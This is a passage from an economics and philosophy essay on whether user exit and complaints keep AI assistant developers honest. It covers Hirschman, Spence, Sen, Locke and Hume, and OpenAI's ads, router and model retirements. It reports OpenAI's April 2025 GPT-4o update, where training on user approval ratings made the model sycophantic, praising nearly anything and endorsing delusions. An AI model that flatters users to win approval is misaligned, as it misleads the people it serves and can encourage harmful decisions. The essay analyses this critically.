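With honest advice, she would stop whenever there was nothing left to learn and get 0.6 on average. Suppose first that only providers 1 and 2 exist. Both want her to continue every time, and if both always tell her to, she gets 0.55. Neither gains by becoming honest, because that would lower provider 1's payoff from 0.85 to 0.75 and provider 2's from 0.75 to 0.70. The theorem for users who pick one provider doesn't rule this out. The smallest possible alignment error, ε, is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that she comes within 0.2 of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her.

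If provider 3 replaces provider 2, the simple average of providers 1 and 3 matches the user's values exactly. If she starts with provider 1, provider 3 can win her over with honest advice, which raises provider 3's payoff from 0.25 to 0.45 and gives her the full 0.6. A provider with no stake in the length of the conversation would also satisfy the condition, because the average could put all its weight on that provider.

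A shared bias removes the theorem's guarantee, but users won't necessarily do badly. Unlike the providers in the theorem, real developers earn nothing when a user talks to a rival's assistant. Provider 2 would rather have a user who sometimes stops early than no user at all, so it has a reason to offer honest advice if the user would recognise it. This incentive to be more honest than rivals is weak wherever users can't tell which assistant is honest.

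### How alike the assistants are

Some real biases differ in direction from one developer to another. Collina and colleagues mention concern that developers train models to promote their own politics, citing press coverage of Grok's "war on 'woke'". A user who distrusts one company's politics can choose a company with different politics. Developers also differ in their advertising incentives. Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue outside consumer subscriptions and so has less to gain from holding a consumer's attention. They differ less on memory, which OpenAI and Google both turned on by default for most of their users.

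Every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the view the user already leaned towards, so sycophancy looks like a shared bias. Averaging the models' answers would not produce a neutral one.

Models also resemble one another in what they write. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of phone cases.

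*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that such scores exaggerate the resemblance. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these score only about 0.11. But two replies to the same request share a topic and format, so they typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some convergence remains after accounting for this. In a test of replies from the same model, 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas.

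Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" replies.

Two assistants can both describe time as a river even if only one's developer sells advertising, so similar metaphors are weak evidence of similar motives. Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of many replies, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about replies of similar overall quality. They suggest that current methods tend to assume a single standard of quality. If competing developers all make that assumption, they will tend to misread the same people,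 those with minority tastes, even though none of them profits from the error.

### Whether new entrants can serve the people whom large firms misread

Open models and small developers could offer these people an alternative. A downloaded model also gives its user some protection against later changes, because its developer can't shorten its thinking time or alter its manner on the user's computer. It therefore comes close to the fixed policy that Collina and colleagues' theorem assumes. People who can't run a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. By December 2025, OpenRouter listed 75 developers of open models and 90 companies that ran models for customers, and more than 20 of those companies offered some of the same models.

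Being a few months behind the frontier matters little for many purposes. Demirer and colleagues found that most usage went to models well below the best available, and that people used considerably weaker models for role-play than for programming. New developers may therefore find it easiest to enter the market for personal and emotional conversation, where flattery seems most tempting. But companion apps, whose chatbots pressured users not to leave, come largely from specialist companies, so new entrants don't necessarily interpret what users want more honestly than large firms do.

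Open models may also have the faults that users hope to escape. Developers can "distil" a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs, and the smaller model could learn to flatter users as the large one does. The company that runs an open model can also save money by lowering the model's numerical precision or limiting how much text it takes in, and a customer would find either hard to detect.

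Low prices haven't attracted most customers. Open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones of the same measured ability. Their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, although the introduction to Demirer and colleagues' paper puts it below 30% throughout. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about reputation, privacy and support. An entrant that understands its users better would have to overcome the same doubts, and better understanding is harder to demonstrate than a lower price.

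Developers of new closed models face higher barriers because few companies have the data, computing power and expertise to train one at the frontier. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

These costs determine how large a group with misread wants must be before a developer can afford to serve it. Suppose that adapting an open model and running a business around it costs $5 million a year, while training and maintaining a frontier model costs $1 billion. At a margin of $8 per user per month, the first business needs about 52,000 users and the second needs about 10.4 million. If 100,000 people switched assistants because their wants had been misread, they could support only the first business. Their new assistant would understand them better but be some months behind the frontier, and they would have to find it without the phones and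 messaging apps through which Google and Meta reach people.

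## What developers learn from users who leave or complain

When someone cancels a subscription, the developer learns that something is wrong, but not what. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treats customers leaving (exit) and complaining (voice) as two ways for a firm to find out that its product has got worse. When customers complain, the firm also learns the reasons. A cancellation form may ask for a reason, but "too expensive" can mean that the price is too high or that the answers are no longer worth it.

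A small developer can easily fail to notice even that more users are leaving. Suppose that 80 of its 1,000 subscribers leave in an ordinary month. That number will typically vary by about nine in either direction by chance. If a self-serving reading of what users want drives away another 30 people over three months, the developer could easily mistake the ten extra departures a month for chance variation. With a million subscribers, the monthly total would typically vary by fewer than 300, so a proportional increase of 10,000 departures would stand out, though the developer would still have to work out the cause.

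Large developers can partly solve this problem with A/B tests. By comparing how many users leave each version, they can learn quite a lot about the change they chose to test. They learn much less about an assumption that both versions share, and a test that lasts a few weeks will miss people who take months to cancel.

Complaints carry more information than cancellations, but they come from a small and unusual group. Writing a useful complaint takes time, and if it works, users who kept quiet benefit too. Users can give feedback more easily with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Far more people press these buttons than write complaints, but a thumbs-down, like a cancellation, comes without a reason.

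### When the people who could explain leave first

Hirschman worried that exit could make voice weaker. His example was a state school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality notice first, and those who can afford it move their children to private schools. The school then loses the parents who could have said what was wrong and pressed for a remedy. If its funding doesn't depend much on their staying, it can remain bad indefinitely. Hirschman thought a monopoly might be better in such cases, because the demanding parents would have to stay and argue.

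A developer could lose its assistant's best critics in the same way. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 users understand it well enough to explain what it gets wrong about their needs, and 40 of them leave within a month. The developer has lost 4% of its users, well below the deterrence threshold of about 11% in the earlier example, but 80% of those who could have told it what to fix.

The comparison with a school has limits. A parent who moves her child has little reason to attend the old school's meetings, but a programmer who cancels Claude Code can post a detailed explanation that other customers will read. She may not need to leave, since many heavy users pay for two or three assistants and can compare them while complaining about one. Hirschman later acknowledged that exit doesn't always undermine voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving encouraged those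 who wanted to stay to protest.

### The marginal user

A firm that interprets every departure correctly may still give too much weight to users who are close to leaving. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm with some power over its price chooses quality to suit the marginal user, who is nearly indifferent between staying and leaving. The best quality for users as a whole depends on the average user, who may want something different.

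Write P(x, q) for the most that the x-th keenest customer would pay for a product of quality q. A firm that sells to x customers at a single price can charge no more than P(x, q), because the least keen of them would otherwise leave. If it improves quality slightly, it can raise the price only by the amount that this last customer would pay for the improvement. The firm's extra revenue is

x × (what the marginal customer would pay for the improvement)

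while the extra value to its customers is

x × (what the average customer would pay for the improvement)

A firm supplies too little quality for the number of people it serves if its average customer cares more about quality than its marginal customer does, and too much if the marginal customer cares more.

The same thing can happen with an assistant's default settings. Suppose a developer charges a fixed $20 a month and must choose between a fast default and a careful one. It has 900 committed users, who value the fast default at $30 a month and the careful one at $36. Another 100 less committed users value the fast default at $21 and the careful one at $19.

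| | Fast default | Careful default |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay | 1,000 | 900 |
| Developer's revenue | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Value to users, less what they pay | $9,100 | $14,400 |

The developer chooses the fast default, although nine in ten of its users would be better off with the other one. An A/B test that counted how many people stayed would support its choice. The committed users are unhappy with the fast default, but they don't leave, so the test wouldn't show that they are worse off.

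A developer can avoid this conflict by offering both settings, as OpenAI does with its menu of thinking times. But this helps only people who know about the menu and use it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a similar point about personality, saying that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

How demanding marginal users are depends on the product. A free chatbot's marginal user may be someone who tried it once and might not come back, while a coding tool's may be an expert who already pays for a rival. If so, competition favours speed and ease in the chatbot and quality in the coding tool. That fits what happened in early 2026, when OpenAI kept its cut to ChatGPT's standard thinking time and Anthropic reversed its cut to Claude Code's, though the companies may have had other reasons.

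### Who pays for ChatGPT

How much a developer loses when a user leaves depends on whether and how that user was paying. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses. More than nine in ten of the people whose preferences ChatGPT has to predict therefore pay nothing, and individuals who pay for their own use provide less than half of the revenue.

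Since February 2026, OpenAI has also earned money from free users by showing them ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the plan in January and presented free access and the $8-a-month Go plan as ways to make powerful AI available to everyone. Only free and Go users see the ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October, CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the ads would soon run in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

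Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is still a small part of OpenAI's income, which reached $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If about a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, advertising brings in about $1 a year from each of them, or 8 cents a month. One Plus subscriber, at $20 a month, brings in as much as 240 free users. Revenue per user varies a lot, since many countries got the ads only recently, but the average gives an idea of how little advertising revenue OpenAI loses when a typical free user leaves.

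Users who leave because of the ads cost OpenAI even less, because without the ads it would have earned nothing from them. Suppose a developer spends 5 cents a month serving each free user and earns 8 cents from showing them ads. With 1,000 free users and no ads, it loses $50 a month. If it introduces ads and 900 users leave, it makes $3 a month from the remaining 100. With these invented figures, the ads would not become unprofitable however many users left.

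The deterrence threshold is lower if the developer expects some free users to subscribe later. OpenAI has reason to value free users for their future subscriptions, and it may also want to show investors a growing audience. If the prospect of subscriptions is worth 10 cents a month per user, the margin without ads is 5 cents and the threshold falls from 100% to 8/13, or about 62%, so most free users would still have to leave before the ads lowered the developer's profit.

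### When ads drive people to subscribe or to leave

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this decision in more detail. For each question from a free user, the developer chooses whether to show an ad with the answer. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, for example to a rival assistant. An ad earns money immediately but makes her more likely to leave for good, while each ad-free answer she reads makes her more likely to stay and brings her closer to subscribing.

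The developer's best policy is a cutoff rule, under which it shows an ad only when the revenue exceeds the long-term value of leaving the ad out. Suppose an ad would earn 6 cents, and leaving it out would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the user eventually buys a subscription worth $50 to the developer. That increase is worth 5 cents, so the developer shows the ad. Now suppose a good rival appears, and showing the ad would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing a user worth $30. The ad now costs the developer 8 cents in expected future profit, so the developer leaves it out.

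Zhang and colleagues conclude that rivals push developers towards ad-free answers. In their simulations, policies with many ads earned more at first but shrank the user base and slowed subscription growth. A developer that started with many ads and removed them later did not recover all it had lost. These findings support the argument from exit because they mean competition can restrain a profitable practice before users leave in large numbers.

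The result depends on users seeing the ads and disliking them. If an assistant steered people towards sponsors without their noticing, as in the experiment with e-books, the steering wouldn't drive them away. The model also holds the rival's quality fixed, so it doesn't cover the case where the rival fills its own answers with ads.

In the model, the more ads a user has seen, the less experience with the assistant she needs before she decides to subscribe, because subscribers get answers without ads. A developer can therefore profit from annoying her, as long as she subscribes instead of leaving. Its accounts then show a sale, even though she subscribed to escape the ads.

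### When competition is for advertisers

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, the legal scholar Maurice Stucke argues that competition helps users when firms profit by giving them what they want, but can hurt them when firms profit by profiling and influencing them. In the second case, rivals compete to hold people's attention and learn about them, because advertisers pay for both. He gives TikTok, Instagram and YouTube as examples. A new rival to TikTok would give people one more app to choose from, but it would also try to collect their data.

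Stucke's main evidence concerns behavioural advertising, which targets people using data about what they have done. He cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that firms earn around 70% less revenue if they do without it while their competitors use it. A firm that wants to respect its users' privacy therefore has much less to spend on attracting them. If targeted ads earn $1.00 from each user, untargeted ones earn 30 cents, and serving users costs nothing, the deterrence threshold is 70%. He accepts that users would choose differently if asked plainly, and notes that most iPhone owners refused tracking when Apple required apps to ask.

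The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they address different cases. Zhang and colleagues consider ads that users can see and can avoid by switching to a rival, while Stucke considers data collection that users mostly can't see, by companies that all make money the same way. Assistants currently fall somewhere between these cases. ChatGPT's ads are labelled, and Anthropic shows none in Claude, so a user who objects to ads can switch. But she can't easily tell how much of her chat history OpenAI uses to choose ads. If personalisation is on, OpenAI may use her past chats and memories, though it says that advertisers never see them.

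Unlike social media, AI assistants also bring in far more from subscriptions and business customers than from ads. That should keep OpenAI from running ChatGPT mainly for advertisers, at least while ads make up about a fortieth of its revenue. Free users are less protected than paying ones, because their value to the company comes mostly from ads and the chance that they will subscribe. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it keeps them out of chats about health and politics. In September, it began testing agents sponsored by businesses, which will make it harder to separate advertising from answers.

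In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them, and it took both findings as support for expanding to more countries. The findings do show that the test didn't provoke a widespread backlash. But someone can ignore an ad without welcoming it, and closing it takes more effort than scrolling past. Exit could also improve the figures. If the people who most disliked ads left or upgraded to Plus, the remaining users would dismiss fewer of them, even if nobody had changed their mind.

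### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that relying on measurements of what users like can help make a model sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, so it trained the model partly to produce answers that people would approve of. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

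OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update.

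OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update beforehand, but people soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they suggested. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

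The correction almost certainly followed complaints. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it came after widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. Four days is too short for many monthly subscriptions to come up for renewal. OpenAI says it monitored "early usage" as well as feedback over the weekend, so a drop in use could have played a part, but its account doesn't mention one.

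If OpenAI had waited for users to leave, it might have kept the update. Its A/B tests cover usage patterns as well as ratings, and the results were favourable. This fits the experiments in which people rated sycophantic advice highly and wanted more of it. The complaints were informative because people explained what was wrong and gave examples, which they couldn't do through ratings. Some complaints also came from people judging the model's answers to others, who could see that an answer was dangerous when the recipient was pleased with it.

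OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It wrote that although user feedback was critical, "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That is sensible, but it gives the company more discretion to overrule users, not only when they like flattery but also when they want a feature that would cost the company too much.

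### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced most of ChatGPT's models with GPT-5, assuming that people would prefer a single newer system to a list of older ones. The change was obvious to users because the model they had been talking to disappeared from the menu. Many missed its conversational style, and some had relied on it for creative work.

By the next day, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for $20 Plus subscribers, 9to5Mac (2025) reported. It returned for all paying users on August 12. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users called it too reserved. OpenAI had also announced on the day GPT-5 came out that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice mode, but in September it postponed the retirement because some people were attached to that too.

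All of these changes followed complaints. Some users may have cancelled or threatened to, and a threat from paying customers presumably matters to the company, but OpenAI has published no figures on cancellations from that week. It restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users had lost the same model, and there is no reason to think they missed it less, but OpenAI had less to lose if they left.

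OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said feedback about the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it had added controls over warmth and enthusiasm for these newer models. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among the people who could use it. According to *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could choose a model from the menu. If OpenAI counted all users and 8.5% of them paid, as in November, about 1.2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. The figure also leaves out people who used it once or twice a week, and anyone who had already left because OpenAI had begun moving emotional conversations to other models.

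Even 1.2% is a small share, and keeping an old model running costs money that could improve the ones most people use. But the percentage of users who want something doesn't measure how much it matters to them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people so attached to the model that they were trying to recreate it. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers, so some people who left ChatGPT could still have been OpenAI customers.

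OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule despite the February protests. Unlike in August, users had two weeks' notice, the newer models were warmer, and far fewer people were still using GPT-4o. It is impossible to say which of these differences mattered most. It also isn't clear that keeping GPT-4o would have been the right way to serve the people who loved it, given its history of flattery.

### The router

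GPT-5's automatic router was based on a different assumption, that people didn't want to choose between models. Before the launch, Altman presented the router as a solution to a confusing menu (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had some grounds for this, because many users didn't know that the models differed. But people who did know objected to losing control, and they couldn't always tell which model had answered them.

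OpenAI made two corrections at very different speeds. After complaints, it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" on August 12, five days after the launch, though it still expected most people to prefer Auto. It didn't remove automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and Go subscribers until December 11, 18 weeks after the launch.

Among these episodes, the December change is the best candidate for a correction that followed exit, because The Decoder's unnamed source said that the router had reduced daily use. These users had not necessarily left ChatGPT, but they were opening it on fewer days. If the source is right, OpenAI noticed the fall, worked out the cause and acted on it, as a firm should under the argument from exit.

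There are at least two other explanations. One is that OpenAI may again have been responding to voice, since it cited feedback from free and Go users. Paying users had also complained in September that GPT-5's reasoning took too long, and OpenAI had responded by making a shorter thinking time the default. Another is that the change saved money. A fall in use, complaints and lower costs all favoured the same decision, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

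If lost use was the cause, the episode is also a good example of Spence's problem. The marginal users were those who might not open ChatGPT the next day because an answer had been slow. Users who would have come back anyway did not affect the daily count, even if they had received much better answers to hard questions. Exit may therefore have corrected OpenAI's view of what its marginal users wanted while making the default worse for others. Both groups could still select the reasoning model by hand, but few free users had done so before the router was introduced.

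The change also weakens one cynical account of the router. SemiAnalysis argued at the launch that the router was the groundwork for making money from free users. But OpenAI removed it for those users two months before ads began appearing for them, so the company evidently didn't need it for that purpose.

### The wave of cancellations in March 2026

In the largest protest by ChatGPT's users, in early March 2026, people urged one another to "Cancel ChatGPT" because of OpenAI's contract with the US military. They were objecting to something the company had done, which they learned about from the news, and not to a claim about their preferences. They did not have to work out how the assistant judged what they wanted.

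The episode shows that users can leave in large numbers. They had a reason that was easy to explain, many others were leaving at the same time, and Claude was a good alternative from a company whose dispute with the US government over military use of its models was in the news. None of these conditions applies to a small cut in thinking time. The wave is therefore good evidence that a ChatGPT subscription is easy to cancel, but poor evidence that people would cancel because a developer misread what they want.

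The ChatGPT cancellations also show how exit and voice can work together. Customers who cancel usually give no reason, but these people announced theirs, so OpenAI could hardly mistake them for customers who disliked the price. Within days, Altman said that the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. He was responding to public criticism that extended well beyond ChatGPT's customers, so the amendment can't be credited to the cancellations.

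The customers who left in March may have cost OpenAI a good deal of money, but any lasting loss is hard to see in its totals because growth elsewhere would have offset it. Its paying customers reached about 100 million by the autumn, and its quarterly revenue rose by around half. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's during the year, but PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes this partly to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool.

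### Which corrections followed exit

The table lists the main corrections, with the time from the change that users objected to.

| What OpenAI did | Correction | Time taken | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Restored the earlier version | 4 days to begin | Complaints |
| Removed GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users | 5 days | Complaints |
| Launched GPT-5 with a reserved manner | Made it warmer | 8 days | Complaints |
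| Routed questions automatically | Added manual controls | 5 days | Complaints |
| Routed questions automatically | Removed the router for free and Go users | 18 weeks | Reported fall in daily use, complaints and higher costs |
| Signed a military contract | Promised to amend it | Days | Cancellations and public criticism |

Every correction we can attribute with some confidence followed complaints and came within about a week. No correction clearly followed user exit alone. The closest case took more than four months and saved the developer money, so we can learn little from it about whether exit can force a company to give up a profitable interpretation of what its users want.

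This comparison is somewhat unfair to exit. Complaints make news, and OpenAI has an incentive to say that it listened to feedback. If a developer found in an A/B test that a change was driving people away and dropped it, there would be no protest to report and probably no announcement. The public record is therefore more likely to show corrections prompted by voice, and OpenAI may have made many because of exit that outsiders don't know about.

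Complaints may also work only because users can leave. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within five days for people who paid $20 a month and could have switched to Anthropic or Google. A monopoly might have ignored their complaints. We can't tell from these episodes how much the threat of exit mattered, because OpenAI had rivals in all of them.

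## What continued use proves about preference and consent

ChatGPT kept growing through the router, the loss of GPT-4o and the arrival of ads, so most of its users evidently stayed. A developer in that position might claim that it predicted users' choices correctly, that its practices are good for them, or that they authorised those practices by staying. Each claim needs different evidence, though one retention figure can seem to support all three.

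### What staying shows about a prediction

Suppose a developer shortens its assistant's thinking time, predicts that users will stay, and keeps 97% of them. The prediction was right, but it is a weaker claim than "users prefer faster responses", because many people would stay whether or not they liked the change.

Suppose that 97% of users who prefer speed stay, and that 95% of those who dislike the change also stay, some only through inertia. If the developer initially thinks a user is equally likely to be in either group, learning that she stayed should raise its estimate that she prefers speed from 50% to 97/(97 + 95), or 50.5%. Learning that she left should change its estimate more, raising the chance that she dislikes the change from 50% to 5/(3 + 5), or 62.5%.

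An A/B test on millions of users would easily detect a two-percentage-point difference in retention, but it would reveal little about users who disliked the change but had good reasons to stay.

### From choice to welfare

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. On the revealed-preference approach that grew out of his work, someone who picks X when she could have had Y reveals that she ranks X at least as high. Her choices also have to be consistent, so if she picks X when Y is available, she shouldn't reject X for Y another time when she could have either. An economist can then rank her options without asking what she was thinking.

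This ranking measures her welfare only if we assume that the preferences people reveal match their best interest. According to Dalton and Ghosal, standard welfare economics makes this assumption, although considerable evidence shows that people systematically act against their best interest. Glaeser would still recognise the assumption's appeal, since it stops an official or a developer from substituting his own judgement for the user's.

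The economist Amartya Sen made several criticisms of the assumption, one of which was that choices cannot be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers him tea or cocaine. Adding an option he doesn't want reversed his choice between the other two. He is irrational by the consistency condition, but his behaviour makes sense because he learned something about his friend from the offer. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values.

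A user might abandon an assistant after its developer adds an optional feature she would never use, because of what the feature suggests about the company. The developer's records would show her rejecting a product whose only change was an added option.

Sen also argued that people sometimes choose against their own welfare. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he distinguished sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that someone who feels sick at the thought of torture has sympathy with the victims, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it has a commitment. Many of the people who cancelled ChatGPT in March 2026 over the military contract probably acted from commitment, since the product worked as well for them as before. Commitment can also make people stay. For example, a teacher who finds an assistant tiresome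 may keep using it because his pupils benefit from the worksheets.

*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's broader complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done and describe what she does. An assistant's preference model has a similar problem. Developers train it on choices so that it will predict choices, and a high score means that users will probably pick an answer. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is good for them, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their platform that people can keep scrolling through content of no value to them.

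Some economists accept that choices can mislead but still prefer them to the alternatives. Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from behaviour, or measuring it directly, raises serious conceptual difficulties, and he and Antonio Rangel proposed defining welfare in terms of choice instead. This position is reasonable, but it supports a developer less than it might seem to, because a user's choices can conflict. She may renew and keep a fast default, but also press thumbs-down on hurried answers and pick a slower setting whenever she remembers that it exists. A developer that counts only the renewal is selecting the choice that suits its own interests.

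### What a package hides

A user's decision to stay can't show that she wants each part of the product, even if she is well informed and thinks only of herself, because she chooses between whole packages. Suppose she values the parts of an assistant as follows, in dollars a month, and that the best rival is worth $30 to her at the same price.

| Part of the assistant | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Help with work and study | 40 |
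| Memory of past chats | 6 |
| Ads | −3 |
| Shorter thinking time | −8 |
| Whole package | 35 |

She stays because the total, $35, is more than $30. She would pay to be rid of both the ads and the quick answers, but the developer may conclude from her staying that she accepts the first and likes the second. Her decision shows only that the total is above $30. She would also have stayed if shorter thinking had been worth any other amount above −$13 to her, including a large positive one.

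A developer has to let a user choose one part of a product separately to learn what she thinks of it. An off switch for ads would show whether she wants them, if she knew about the switch and could use it without paying or giving anything up. The developer learns less from selling an ad-free plan, because the plan usually comes with other benefits. A ChatGPT user who moves from Go to Plus may want to escape the ads, or she may want to choose her own model.

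Few users want to negotiate every setting, and a package can be a good deal despite its faults, so bundling isn't inherently deceptive. But the more valuable the good parts of a package are, the more a developer can get wrong elsewhere in it before users leave.

### How much misreading a valued product could survive

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much value Americans get from AI. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Claude and all similar tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the lowest payment people would accept.

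Users valued a month of AI at $124.50 on average, up from $98 in July 2025, while the median was about $11.40, up from around $3. The average is much higher than the median because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% refused even $500 to give it up for a month. Multiplying the average by 115 million users gives a consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, of $172 billion a year. The answers already account for the price of AI, since anyone who gives it up also saves the subscription fee. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks these estimates, put the annual total at $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

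Nobody actually paid these respondents or took their assistants away, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer differently when the offer is real. Respondents also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so some of the value they placed on it may come from a fear of falling behind, as with the students on TikTok.

The survey figures suggest that many people are much better off with AI than without it, but they don't prove that a developer's users are well served. Respondents were valuing assistants as they were, including any misreadings of what users want. People who get nearly everything they want could give the same answers as people who would get twice as much from a more faithful assistant.

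It is also easy to misuse the $124.50 as a measure of what one developer can get away with. The question was about losing every AI tool, and a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can go to Claude. Her slack, the loss she will put up with before she leaves, depends on the best rival:

slack = value of her assistant − value of the best rival + cost of switching

Suppose she gets $124.50 of benefit a month from ChatGPT and would get $120.50 from Claude. Switching would take the $60 of time in the earlier example, or $5 a month spread over a year. Her slack is then $9 a month, so she will stay with ChatGPT unless its misreading of her reduces her benefit by more than that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that the gap between assistants is small for most people. After they controlled for how often and for what people used AI, those who used more AI tools did not value AI significantly more,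 which they suggest may mean that the tools are close substitutes.

If every developer misreads her in the same way, the error lowers the value of ChatGPT and Claude equally, so she has no reason to switch. She can escape it only by giving up AI altogether, which she won't do until the loss reaches $124.50 a month. The survey's figures therefore measure how much users will lose to a fault that all assistants share before they quit.

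Even a fault that every provider shares can drive users away if it is serious enough, because many users value AI much less than she does. By the survey's median, a practice that cost every user $12 a month would drive more than half of them away from AI, far above the 11% deterrence threshold in the earlier example. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, so those who stayed would disproportionately be the heaviest users, who have the most to lose when providers misjudge what they want.

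### The passenger on the ship

A developer could concede all this and still say that users agreed to its practices, since they knew they could leave. John Locke made a similar argument about governments in his *Second Treatise* of 1689. Few people expressly promise to obey a government, so Locke argued that anyone who enjoys some part of its territory tacitly consents to its laws. Owning land is enough, and so is lodging there for a week or travelling freely on the highway. The obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so a traveller who leaves is free of it.

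David Hume argued in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract" that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. To say the peasant consents by staying, Hume argued, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the ocean.

Most users of AI assistants are in a much better position than Hume's passenger. They chose to sign up, they can easily switch to another assistant, and annual retention of 45% or less shows that subscribers can and do leave. Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.40, so for them even quitting AI altogether would hardly compare to drowning. The comparison fits better for an employee whose company chose her assistant, or for someone who found that Meta AI had been added to her WhatsApp.

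But Hume had a further objection that having alternatives doesn't answer. He wrote that a person can give implied consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. A user who doesn't know that her assistant has started to favour cheaper answers can't think she is accepting this by staying. She has consented to use the assistant, and she may have clicked to accept its terms, but her silence about the cheaper answers doesn't show that she accepts them. Being able to switch to another assistant helps her only after someone has told her about the change.

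Locke wanted to show that the traveller has a duty to obey the law, whereas a developer needs permission to act on its own view of what a user wants. A user can accept a duty to follow a service's rules without giving the provider authority to decide what is good for her.

### Exit as protection from arbitrary power

Perhaps users don't need to consent to each practice if they can always leave. This argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Its modern form, which owes most to Philip Pettit, defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

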